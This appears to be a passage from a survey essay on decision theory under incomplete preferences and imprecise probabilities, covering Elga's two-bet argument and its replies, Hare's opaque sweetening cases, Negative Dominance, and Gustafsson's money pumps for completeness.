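A person who asks for a coin toss might also be hedging. The Γ-maximin agent has complete preferences, but it values each of the two tickets at 1 and a fair toss between them at 2, so it would pay to have a coin decide. An experimenter who took its request for indecision would be wrong. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) address this by working out which choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences under uncertainty, including ones that favour hedging. Choices outside that set reveal an inability to rank the options. They find that when people's choices don't fit expected utility with a single probability, flexible models with complete preferences often can't explain them either. They attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

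This is good evidence that some people have gaps in their preferences, but it doesn't show whether having them is rational. The money-pump argument is about what would happen to a person in a series of trades that may never take place, and a person can have gaps without protecting themselves against such a series. Some of Halevy and colleagues' participants randomise because they can't rank the options, and Danan shows that this habit can be exploited.

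Evidence about whether inertia lasts bears more directly on Mandler's view. Mandler sees no reason for inertia to fade if keeping the status quo serves people's interests. *Taste uncertainty and status quo effects in consumer choice* offers a competing model, in which people are unsure how much they will enjoy what they buy and weigh gains and losses of utility differently. It implies that some status quo effects may fade as people gain experience of a market. But fading wouldn't necessarily count against incomplete preferences when the gaps come from uncertain beliefs. Suppose experience narrowed the rain agent's range of probabilities from between 1/4 and 3/4 to between 0.45 and 0.55. The range of prices at which it would neither buy nor sell a rain ticket would then shrink from between 1 and 3 to between 1.8 and 2.2, so it would trade more often while following the same rule.

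## Two bets refused one at a time, 2010 onwards

An agent that keeps what it has unless every model favours a change can refuse two offers that together guarantee a profit. The rain and dry tickets at 1.5 each were one example. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) uses a similar pair of offers to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has a single, precise probability for everything.

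Elga starts with a case where requiring a precise probability seems implausible. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% seems a better answer than any single number to how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga thinks giving a range is a mistake, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He allows that two rational agents with the same evidence might have different probabilities, as long as each probability is precise.

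### Elga's bets

Let H be any proposition, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. (These bets are different from the tickets called A and B in earlier examples.) The agent knows that it will be offered bet A and, immediately after it accepts or refuses, bet B. It cares only about money, and its opinion about H won't change between the two offers.

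Under a model that gives H probability h, bet A is worth 15 − 25h and bet B is worth 25h − 10. Elga lets h range from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Choice | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bet A is worth taking if h is below 0.6 and bet B if h is above 0.4, so neither is worth taking under every model. The agent may refuse bet A and then bet B, and end up with nothing when it could have had 5 for certain by taking both. An agent with a single probability would never refuse both, because refusing bet A requires a probability of at least 0.6 and refusing bet B requires one of at most 0.4.

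Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of the bets. It needn't accept both, because an agent confident of H may reasonably prefer bet B alone. According to Bradley, Hammond used a similar example against Levi's rule in 1988.

### Why refusals don't add up

The trades an agent accepts can't add up to a sure loss, because each has a positive expected value under every model, and so does their sum. But the agent refuses a gamble if even one model gives it an expected value of zero or less, and that can be a different model for each gamble. Here, bet A has a negative expected value under the models with h above 0.6, and bet B has one under the models with h below 0.4. No model gives both bets a negative expected value, since the two values always add up to 5.

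Bet B amounts to paying 10 for a ticket that pays 25 if H is true, and bet A amounts to selling that ticket for 15. The agent would buy the ticket only for less than 2.5 and sell it only for more than 20, so it refuses both bets. Someone who took both would gain 5 whether or not H is true.

Elga remarks that such a pair exists for any agent with an imprecise probability. Suppose one model gives an event probability p, another gives it a higher probability q, and c is a number between them. Someone offers to sell the agent, for slightly less than c, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and offers to buy the same ticket from it for slightly more than c. Buying the ticket has an expected loss under the first model and selling it has an expected loss under the second, so an inertial agent refuses both offers and forgoes the difference between the prices. The unanimity rule therefore protects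 against sure losses but not against forgoing a sure gain, unless the set contains only one model.

### No good plan has Bewley's inertia property

Elga's bets, like the rain and dry tickets, do not satisfy Bewley's independence assumption. When the agent foresees its options, a plan has Bewley's inertia property if it uses each option only where doing so is an improvement under every model.

Suppose a plan has the inertia property. Payoffs add up, so taking bet B, the last offer, changes the plan's value by 25h − 10 whether or not the agent holds bet A. This is negative under some models, so the plan cannot include bet B. Taking bet A then changes the plan's value by 15 − 25h, which is also negative under some models, so the plan cannot include bet A either. The only plan with the property is therefore to refuse both bets. Accepting both yields 5 more in every state, so no undominated plan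 has the property.

Both bets are about H, and whatever makes one bad makes the other good, so refusing both is not the best plan under any model.

### The rules Elga rejects

Elga's challenge is to say how an agent with many models should choose. He divides the possible answers into rules that are too permissive, rules that are too strict, and rules under which the agent considers more than one choice at a time.

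A permissive rule treats each bet as optional, so the agent may refuse both. Elga finds this absurd, but admits that he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Levi had already accepted that an agent may refuse both. He thought an agent could rely on one permissible probability in one decision and a different one in the next. Elga also quotes Seidenfeld's 1984 remark that he was sure cowards could be rational, a reply to a story that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as somebody who would refuse both sides of a bet at favourable odds.

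A strict rule gives exact betting odds. Under the midpoint rule, for example, an agent whose probabilities for H range from 10% to 80% bets as if the probability were 45%, and so accepts both of Elga's bets. But the agent must also set a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. It's hard to see how evidence that can't support a precise probability could support a precise price.

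Sarah Moss later pointed out that the rule is worse than this, because an agent that follows it may not bet like any rational agent with precise probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and the agent's probabilities for each horse winning range from 0 to 1. The midpoint of each range is 1/2, so the agent would pay 0.49 for a ticket on each horse that pays 1 if that horse wins. The three tickets cost 1.47 and return 1, a sure loss of 0.47 that the unanimity rule would have prevented.

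Elga considers three rules that link the two choices. Under the first, acting narrows the agent's beliefs. An agent that refuses bet A discards the models on which it was worth taking, which leaves probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. Bet B is then worth between 5 and 10, so the agent accepts it. Elga objects that a rational agent shouldn't change its opinion without new evidence. Under this rule, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

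Under the second rule, the agent's beliefs stay the same, but when it refuses bet A it plans to accept bet B, and later it does so. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She is offered bet B in two situations, one where she has already refused bet A and one where B is the only bet she is offered. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same in both, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in the first and let her refuse it in the second. He says that if breaking a plan doesn't bother her, a rule against breaking plans has no more to recommend it than "Don't break mirrors!" He acknowledges that defenders of resolute choice disagree.

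Under the third rule, each refusal is permissible but the sequence of two refusals isn't. Elga thinks Sally's case defeats this rule too, because refusing bet B would complete a forbidden sequence in one situation but not in the other.

Sally's case is a good argument against requiring her to accept bet B after she has refused bet A. By then she can no longer get the 5, and she can't rank the two options left, bet B and nothing. But it is a weaker argument against letting her follow a plan. When her preferences don't determine a choice, she has to choose in some other way, and she loses nothing she cares about by keeping to a plan. Sally can use Bewley's inertia to avoid the missed gain, but she isn't irrational if she ignores it, so someone who relies on it still has to reject Elga's premise.

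### Caution with foresight

Elga originally counted Γ-maximin among the rules that let the agent refuse both bets, but he was wrong about agents that look ahead. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not work against it.

If the agent accepts bet A, it can then keep only bet A, with a lowest expected value of −5, or add bet B and have 5 for certain, so it adds bet B. If it refuses bet A, it also refuses bet B, which alone has a lowest expected value of −7.5. A sophisticated agent therefore sees the first choice as between 5 and 0, and accepts bet A.

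A naive Γ-maximin agent gets the 5 too, since accepting both bets is the plan with the highest minimum, and it has no reason to depart from that plan later. Only a myopic agent, which considers bet A as if no other bet would follow, refuses both. Sally's case isn't an objection to this solution either. The agent treats bet B differently depending on whether it holds bet A, but holding bet A changes what it would end up with.

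This reply accepts Elga's premise and offers a decision rule that meets it. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends the same rule but also questions the premise. The premise doesn't follow from the principle that one shouldn't choose a dominated option, because the agent is never asked to choose between both bets and neither. It decides first about bet A and then about bet B, and neither decision is between a dominated option and the option that dominates it.

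Chandler therefore weakens the premise. The agent must accept at least one bet if it is also certain that it will choose rationally at the second offer, knows its own beliefs, is certain that its beliefs about H won't change, and will remember its first choice. He proves that Γ-maximin satisfies this version for any range of probabilities. If the lowest value of h is above 0.4, an agent that refuses bet A then accepts bet B. Otherwise, refusing bet A has a minimum value of at most 0 and accepting it has a minimum value of at least 5, so the agent accepts bet A.

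He also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance fail even the weaker version. These rules permit either choice at the second offer, so the agent can't predict what it will do then. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to taking bet B, whatever it does first. At h = 0.8, refusing bet A is worth 5 and accepting it is worth 0, so the agent may refuse. When bet B arrives, it may refuse again because some of its models have low values of h.

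Foresight doesn't help an agent with inertia either, if its status quo is whatever it currently holds. The agent predicts that it will refuse bet B whether or not it takes bet A, so its choice is between bet A alone and nothing. It therefore refuses bet A too and still ends up with nothing.

Elga acknowledges in the errata that Γ-maximin, the obvious rule to switch to, can make an agent pay to avoid free information.

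### Denying the premise

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit, but do not require, refusing both bets. They also think Sahlin and Weirich's solution gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

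Their most interesting objection is that Elga's argument would prove too much. Someone who can't rank two goods, such as a career in music and one in law, can also make a series of permissible choices and end up with less than they could have had. If that showed that one of the attitudes behind the choices was irrational, no goods could be incommensurable. Some people would accept this conclusion, but it isn't about probabilities, so Elga's argument needs the support of a general argument for completeness.

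The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that imprecise probabilities are a bad model of belief. An agent may have good reason to suspend judgement about H even if this makes its choices harder. This is a fair reply to a claim about belief, but it does little to help an agent decide what to do when offered two bets.

The case for the premise is strongest when the agent knows everything in advance, because it can then easily see and avoid the loss, and ending up with nothing isn't bad luck. But the agent's preferences don't make it refuse the bets. If it has no inertia, its preferences merely permit each refusal, as they permit the trades from A+ to B to A. If it has inertia and considers only what it holds, its rule requires both refusals, so the rule seems to be at fault.

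### Making one model answer for both choices

Moss and Susanna Rinard accept that something is wrong with refusing both bets, so they change the decision rule. Moss's agent identifies with one model at a time. If it identifies with h = 0.7, it refuses bet A and accepts bet B. If it identifies with h = 0.5, it accepts both. It refuses both only if, between the two offers, it switches from a model with h of at least 0.6 to one with h of at most 0.4, which rarely happens on Moss's theory.

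This resembles the rule under which acting narrows the agent's beliefs, but the poncho isn't a problem here. The agent keeps all its models and acts on one of them, so it doesn't become more confident of rain. Moss also compares Elga's problem to a moral dilemma to explain why people have conflicting intuitions about it.

Rinard's theory treats the models as different ways of making a vague opinion precise. A choice is determinately permissible only if it is permissible on every model. Refusing bet A is permissible on some models but not on others, so it's indeterminate whether the agent may refuse it. The same is true of bet B. But refusing both bets isn't permissible on any model, so it is determinately wrong.

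This gives a neat answer to Sally's case. Whether or not she has refused bet A, it's indeterminate whether she may refuse bet B, so she faces the same requirements in both situations. If she refuses both, one of the refusals was definitely a mistake, but there is no fact about which one. The drawback is that the theory gives Sally no guidance when she faces bet B.

Rohan Sud's rule is more definite. It requires the agent to accept bet A, because refusing could be the start of two refusals, which no model supports, whereas anything the agent might do after accepting is best under some model. If bet B came first, the agent would have to accept B instead, so the person making the offers can choose which bet the agent must take. Bradley notes that the rule also has trouble with Hammond's version, in which every first choice could lead to a sequence that no model supports.

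### Picking a plan and keeping to it

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, defend imprecise beliefs without discussing Elga by name. They argue that avoiding dominated choices requires an agent to behave as if it had some precise probability, but not to believe that probability or use it in making decisions. An agent that accepts both of Elga's bets behaves as if h were 0.5, but it may have accepted them only because the pair pays 5 for certain.

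They suggest that the agent first work out which plans are permissible given all its models, then pick any of them. Here it could plan to take both bets or either one alone, but not to refuse both. *Winning isn't enough* acknowledges in a footnote that not everyone accepts this appeal to plans. On Brian Hedden's time-slice view of rationality, the agent at the second offer is in effect a different decision-maker and has no duty to save its earlier self from a loss.

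An exchange in the comments shows that an agent can still be inconsistent if it works out the permissible plans afresh at every step. It might refuse bet A because it plans to take bet B, then reconsider, find that taking bet B and taking nothing are both permissible, and take nothing. To prevent this, it must also rule out any option that was dominated from its earlier point of view. Another comment notes an odd result when the agent breaks deadlocks by betting as little as possible. The agent rules out refusing both bets because accepting both is better. It then takes bet B alone, although it can't rank bet B above doing nothing and its tie-breaking rule favours doing nothing.

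Applying inertia to whole plans avoids that oddity. If the agent's status quo is to refuse everything, accepting both bets is the only one of the three alternatives that is better under every model, so the agent adopts that plan. Once it holds bet A, giving up the plan is not better under every model, so it follows through and ends up with 5.

### Foreseen, possible and surprising offers

That solution works only if the agent knows about bet B when it decides about bet A. A commenter relies on the same point in a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He would decline two-to-one odds on one of two unfamiliar teams, but if he knew he would get the same odds on the other team, he would take both bets and make a certain profit. He thinks an agent that foresees both offers is choosing among four plans and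 can rule out the worst one. He concedes that this is close to Elga's rule about sequences. He adds that an agent that planned to take only the second bet wouldn't change its mind without new information. But an agent with a gap never preferred the second bet to nothing, so it could refuse the bet without changing its mind about anything.

Now suppose bet B might not be offered. Every model assigns probability s to the offer, whether or not H is true. If the agent accepts bet A and plans to accept bet B if it comes, its expected gain is −5 + 10s at h = 0.8 and 12.5 − 7.5s at h = 0.1. The second value is positive for every s, but the first is positive only if s is more than 1/2, so only then does this plan beat refusing everything under every model. At lower values of s, no available plan does, and maximality permits the agent to refuse both bets.

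The result changes if the agent can accept only part of a bet. It can then accept a fraction s of bet A and plan to accept all of bet B if it is offered. This plan is worth 5s under every model, so ignoring the possible offer of B is a mistake by the agent's own standards, however unlikely that offer is. The same is true in Bewley's insurance example, where the person could borrow slightly more to prepare for an unlikely offer.

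If bet B comes as a complete surprise, the agent refuses bet A without being able to plan for B, and can then no longer get the certain 5. Elga's premise doesn't cover this case, because he assumes the agent knows about both offers from the start. An agent with a single probability would still have taken at least one of the bets, even without a plan or a warning, but if it took only one, it could have lost 10.

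## Opaque sweetening: improving an option without knowing which one you will get, 2010 to the present

Elga's agent can miss a certain profit because its models disagree about a probability. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010), published the same year, presents a problem about an agent that knows the probabilities but can't rank the prizes.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Doody retells Hare's case in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. An agent has no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, even when a dollar is added to either one, so this is a gap in its preferences and not a tie. A fair coin has decided which of two closed boxes contains the ski voucher and which contains the beach voucher, and the agent doesn't know how the coin landed. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and the agent must choose a box.

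| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Plain box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

One way to decide is to fill in the agent's missing preferences in every possible way. Call a ranking a completion if it keeps all the preferences the agent has and leaves no gaps. Let u be a utility function for any completion, with S and B for the two holidays and S+ and B+ for the same holidays with a dollar. The expected utility of the sweetened box minus that of the plain box is

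½[u(S+) + u(B+)] − ½[u(B) + u(S)] = ½[u(S+) − u(S)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Both brackets on the right are positive because every completion, whichever holiday it favours, ranks a holiday with a dollar above the same holiday without it. The unanimity rule, applied here to a set of utility functions instead of a set of probability models, therefore requires the agent to take the sweetened box.

The agent can also consider each state separately. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between the ski holiday with a dollar and the beach holiday, and the agent has no preference. If it landed tails, the choice is between the beach holiday with a dollar and the ski holiday, and again the agent has no preference. The agent therefore already knows that it wouldn't prefer the contents of the sweetened box to those of the plain one, so it is hard to see why it should have to take the sweetened box.

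Hare calls the first approach prospectism, because it compares the chances that each option gives of each outcome. He calls the second deferentialism, because it lets the agent defer to its better-informed self. A review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates deferentialism with a rescue. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one particular person in 3 hours and a different one in 2.5. According to deferentialism, you may still have no preference between the slower and faster rescues when you don't know which person you would reach sooner.

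### What the agent could say for itself

Hare cautiously sides with prospectism. He argues that the extra dollar gives the agent a reason to take the sweetened box, and that the agent has no reason to take the plain one, since anything it can say for the plain box is equally true of the other. Doody imagines someone asking the agent afterwards to explain its choice. If it took the plain box, it can't say that it wanted a chance of skiing, because the sweetened box offered the same chance.

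Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the opposite view with a principle she calls LINK. Under LINK, you must choose an option if you are certain that it will bring about more value than the other, and you may choose either if you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other.

In her example, a donor can give cash to either a free meals programme or a school arts programme, and can't rank the two. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller walking east would welcome a lift. On every completion, driving east has the higher expected value. But the donor knows that adding the lift to either donation wouldn't make it better than the other, so by LINK driving west is permissible too.

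Schoenfield defends LINK by arguing that expected value matters only as a guide to value. If you know that spinach won't make you healthier than kale, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer advising you about your health. She says that theories that violate LINK involve an "expected-value fetish".

She has two replies to Hare. The first is that the donor's reason for driving west may be to help whichever programme is there, which isn't a reason for driving east. This seems weak, because the donor doesn't care where a programme is, just as Hare's agent doesn't care about boxes. The second is that reasons don't always add up, especially when small improvements don't settle a comparison. This is stronger, but she would need to explain why the dollar should count for nothing when the two boxes offer the same chances of everything else.

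Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield also defended the state-by-state approach in 2014. Their principle, Competitiveness, says that an option is permissible if there is no state in which it does worse than an alternative. They support it by analogy with the standard principle that an option is permissible if it does at least as well as every alternative in every state. Doody replies that the analogy fails because options tied in every state are equivalent in everything the agent cares about, so it can't matter which one the agent takes. Options with unranked outcomes aren't equivalent in this way, and the agent might still have grounds for taking the one with better prospects.

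### Paying for the box or rolling a die

Although Doody rejects these arguments for the state-by-state approach, he thinks prospectism has a worse problem. Suppose the agent can pay 10 cents for the sweetened box or roll a die for free. One face gives it the plain box, and the other five give it the sweetened one. Paying leaves it with a holiday and 90 cents. Rolling gives it the same chances of each holiday and a 5/6 chance of a dollar. If the agent values small sums in proportion to their size, that chance is worth about 83 cents, so prospectism requires it to pay.

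But rolling never turns out worse than paying. If the die gives the agent the sweetened box, it gets the same holiday as if it had paid, and has 10 cents more. If the die gives it the plain box, it gets the other holiday and no dollar, which it can't rank against the outcome of paying. In Doody's terms, rolling predominates over paying, and he thinks an option that predominates over all others must be permissible. Hare's defence doesn't help here, because the agent now has a reason to roll.

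A prospectist can answer that this comparison includes the 10 cents that rolling probably gains but leaves out the 90 cents it may lose. The loss is left out only because it comes with a change of holiday, which is as likely to be from skiing to the beach as the reverse.

Doody claims only that choosing a predominant option is permissible. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) uses an example with three equally likely states to show that if an agent had to prefer such options, its preferences could form a cycle.

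| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |
| Second | Ski holiday | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday |
| Third | Beach holiday | Ski holiday | Ski holiday and $1 |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two, so it predominates over the second. Likewise, the second predominates over the third, and the third over the first. An agent that preferred each to the next would be as easy to exploit as the dean's candidate. A prospectist is indifferent among the three gambles because they offer the same chances, so it would pay nothing to swap.

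### The same chances in different states

Ralf Bader argued in 2018 that the state-by-state approach conflicts with stochastic dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Francis and Gustafsson illustrate it with a coin toss. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but almost anybody would choose the first, because an even chance of $4 or $2 is better than an even chance of $3 or $1. By the same principle, the agent should take the sweetened box.

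Francis and Gustafsson first argue against deferring to a better-informed self. Suppose one gamble adds a dollar to the ski holiday on heads and the other adds it on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you will prefer one of them, so you already know that you won't be indifferent then. Yet you should be indifferent now. Anyone who defends deferring must therefore explain why an agent may adopt its future self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

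They also dispute the claim that prospectism ignores outcomes. Suppose a coin decides whether you become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which you would find more fulfilling. Before seeing the result, you can accept it or reverse it and get an extra dollar of salary. Reversing it doesn't change your prospects of fulfilment and slightly improves your prospects of pay. Both considerations are about how your life may turn out, even though you can't combine them to rank the two careers.

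Their positive argument begins with a definition. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails. They assume three things:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- It ignores states in which two gambles have the same outcome. This is the sure-thing principle.
- It is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect it cares about.

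The first two assumptions imply that coin-flip indifference is transitive. Let X be an apple, Y poison and Z an orange, and write a gamble over three equally likely states as a list of its outcomes. In the sequence XZY, YZX, ZYX, ZXY, each gamble differs from the one before by a single exchange between two states, either of X and Y or of Y and Z. The apple and the orange are both better than poison in every respect, so the agent is indifferent at each step. It is therefore indifferent between XZY and ZXY, which differ only in how they assign the apple and the orange to the first two states. So it is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it can't rank them.

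In Hare's case, this means the agent is indifferent to swapping the two vouchers in the plain box's row of the table. After the swap, the plain box has the ski holiday on heads and the beach holiday on tails, and the sweetened box is better by a dollar in each state. By transitivity, the agent must prefer the sweetened box to the original plain one.

A defender of incomplete preferences can accept all three assumptions, since the unanimity rule satisfies them and the argument still allows the agent to leave the holidays unranked. Someone who also wants to defend the state-by-state approach must reject one of the assumptions. The third looks the most open to challenge, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that rejecting it means abandoning almost all reasoning from chances, even about outcomes the agent can rank.

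### A lottery better than anything in it

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a weaker principle that keeps some of the appeal of looking at outcomes. Under Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The principle allows a preference for the sweetened box, because the ski holiday with a dollar is better than the ski holiday without one, and it doesn't matter that the two occur in different states. Lederman proves that the principle is compatible with stochastic dominance.

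Negative Dominance conflicts with expected-value reasoning. Suppose a consumer likes apples and oranges but can't say whether gaining four of either fruit and losing two of the other is better or worse than making no trade. A coin toss decides which of the two trades takes place. On average, the consumer gains one apple and one orange, which is an improvement, so expected-value reasoning favours the toss. But neither trade is better than no trade, so Negative Dominance forbids preferring the toss. Lederman notes that the consumer will take home only one of the lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself.

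Lederman's main result is that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom (mixing two options with a third doesn't change which is better), given a rich set of outcomes and some natural constraints on incomplete preferences. He keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence, and proves that a theory of this kind is consistent. One could instead hold that the agent can always rank at least one of the two trades against no trade, but it would be odd if an agent that can't rank four apples against two oranges could always rank four oranges against two apples.

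The third way out is to drop Negative Dominance, as anyone who applies the unanimity rule to incomplete values must do. Francis and Gustafsson support this with a choice between job packages. The plain offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery offer is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 with 30 days. Someone who values both goods linearly would prefer the plain offer, even if they couldn't rank it against either package the mystery offer might yield. This is a convincing counterexample for people with such values. Francis and Gustafsson also turn Schoenfield's complaint around by objecting that Negative Dominance involves an "overall-ranking fetish".

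### Two people and two careers

Negative Dominance is also a premise in an argument that there is no incompleteness, at least in how good lives and outcomes are. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider an artist's life and a banker's life, where neither is better and the two are not equally good. A single coin toss determines the lives of two people.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
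|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Artist, slightly improved | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Besides Negative Dominance, applied here to what is better rather than to preferences, they use four premises:

- Richness: the outcomes and lotteries that the argument needs are among those that betterness applies to.
- Personal Good: suppose each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. If one lottery gives everybody at least as good a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, and gives somebody a better chance, then that lottery is better.
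- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two unranked lives one person has, the outcomes are unranked too.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is unranked against two others, one can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person without changing that.

Incomparability Transmission implies that an outcome with one artist and one banker is unranked against an outcome with two artists and against one with two bankers. Small Improvements implies that this remains true when one of the two artists has a slightly better life. (A similar argument works if only a slight worsening is possible.) So neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better than Lottery 1. But Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better, because it gives the first person better chances and the second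 person the same chances. Therefore, either at least one premise is false or the artist's and banker's lives are ranked.

Tarsney and colleagues use similar arguments against gaps between existence and non-existence, and between whole populations. They think the most natural response for someone committed to incompleteness is to reject Negative Dominance, especially if that person regards a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. For example, if the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it, the heads outcome of Lottery 2 is better than anything in Lottery 1 on a complete ranking that places artists higher, and the tails outcome is better on one that places bankers higher. Every complete ranking therefore makes some outcome of Lottery 2 better than anything in Lottery 1, but no single outcome is better on all of them.

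Deferentialists can't reject Negative Dominance, because their state-by-state principle implies it. One remaining option is to give up Personal Good, as Bader told Tarsney and colleagues he would. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be.

The two principles also conflict when every outcome can be ranked, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In an example from *Share the Sugar*, the first state has a probability of 1/3, and each later state takes a third of the probability that remains. One person exists in state 1, three in state 2, seven in state 3, and so on. In each state, the people added since the previous state have a welfare of −1 each and everyone else has +1, so the total is −1. Each person's chance of a good life, given that they exist, is 2/3. Reversing all the signs makes the total +1 in every state and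 each person's chance 1/3. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better, although its total is certain to be lower. So at least one of the two principles fails for reasons unrelated to incompleteness, which weakens the argument against incomplete values.

### When the models disagree about the boxes

In all these cases, the agent knows the chances but can't rank the prizes. An agent may instead be able to rank the prizes but be unsure where they are. For example, one box contains $100 and the other is empty, and someone adds a dollar to one of them. The probability p that the sweetened box has the $100 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

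| | Expected value if p = 0.3 | Expected value if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | 31 | 71 |
| Plain box | 70 | 30 |

The unanimity rule doesn't require the agent to take the sweetened box, because the sweetening would have to exceed $40 to make that box better under every model. The agent prefers the box with the $100 in each state but has a gap between the boxes, whereas in Hare's case it has a preference between the boxes despite a gap in each state.

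If the agent's values are complete, the unanimity rule can't violate LINK. If the agent is certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, that option has a higher expected value under every model. If it is certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, then, because its values are complete, it is certain that they are equally good, and their expected values are the same under every model. Schoenfield concludes that theories of imprecise probabilities need replacing too, but her argument applies only when the agent also has incomplete values.

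The same is true of Negative Dominance. Earlier, the agent preferred a fair toss between the rain and dry tickets to 1.6 in cash, although it preferred neither ticket to the cash. This isn't a violation, because a ticket isn't a final outcome. The toss can end with a payment of 4, which the agent prefers to 1.6.

Suppose a fair coin, independent of the weather, determines which of two boxes holds the rain ticket and which holds the dry ticket, and one box also contains an extra 0.1. The sweetened box is then worth 2.1 under every model, and the plain one is worth 2. The agent prefers the sweetened box now but will have no preference once it sees how the coin landed. It loses a preference in the same way when news about the drug dilates its probability for heads.

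### Switching after the coin is revealed

Peterson (2015) objects in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* that prospectism permits a series of losing trades. In Kaivanto's account of the objection (*Ensemble prospectism*, 2017), the agent goes through the simple money pump, swapping A+ for B and then B for A, with a different completion permitting each swap. The agent then pays a little to turn A back into A+.

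Kaivanto proposes choosing by a vote among the completions. Three strict rankings put A+ above A: A+ > B > A, B > A+ > A, and A+ > A > B. Two of them put A+ above B, so the agent keeps A+. This stops the pump, but the result depends on which options are on the list. B also beats A by two votes to one, but if the list contained an improved B instead of an improved A, A would beat B by the same margin.

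The same weakness affects an agent that takes the sugar. Suppose it chooses the sweetened box and learns that the coin landed heads, so it has the ski holiday and a dollar. Someone offers to swap both for the beach holiday if the agent also pays a 10-cent fee. Its preferences permit the swap but don't require it, and an agent with inertia refuses.

If the agent would pay to switch however the coin landed, it always ends up with what was in the plain box, less 10 cents, when it could have had the plain box for free. On every completion, this plan is also worse than keeping the sweetened box. The agent has the same problem as the one that would sell its ticket for 31 whatever the news, and the remedy is also the same: to treat its original plan as the status quo.

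A deferentialist doesn't lose a preference this way, because it has none between the boxes before or after it sees the coin. But its indecision can cost it money when it faces the choice repeatedly. Suppose it faces two pairs of boxes, with a separate coin for each pair, and takes the plain box both times. Half the time, the coins land differently, and it gets one holiday of each kind. The sweetened boxes would have given it the same two holidays plus $2.

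## Gustafsson's money pumps for completeness and the replies, 2022 to 2026

In the cases so far, such as the short series of trades from A+ to B to A, an agent with a preferential gap could take a loss but did not have to. In the completeness chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that a longer series of offers forces a loss, so a rational agent with a gap would have to pay for something it could have kept for free.

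### Which of the two trades was the mistake?

Gustafsson thinks an agent that ends up with A has gone wrong somewhere, so one of its two choices must have been irrational.

The agent might reason that the second choice is the mistake, because passing up A+ was rational only if it now keeps B. Gustafsson replies that the agent can no longer get A+, so having passed it up is a sunk cost. He relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a choice point doesn't depend on any part of the tree that the agent can't reach from there. In his view, only the agent's preferences between the remaining options should guide it, and it has no preference between A and B.

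Gustafsson therefore considers the first choice irrational. In 2016 he argued that giving up A+ is irrational only if the agent later takes A. He now rejects this because whether a choice is rational shouldn't depend on what actually happens afterwards, so giving up A+ is irrational even if the agent then keeps B. This is the precaution that blocked the short series earlier.

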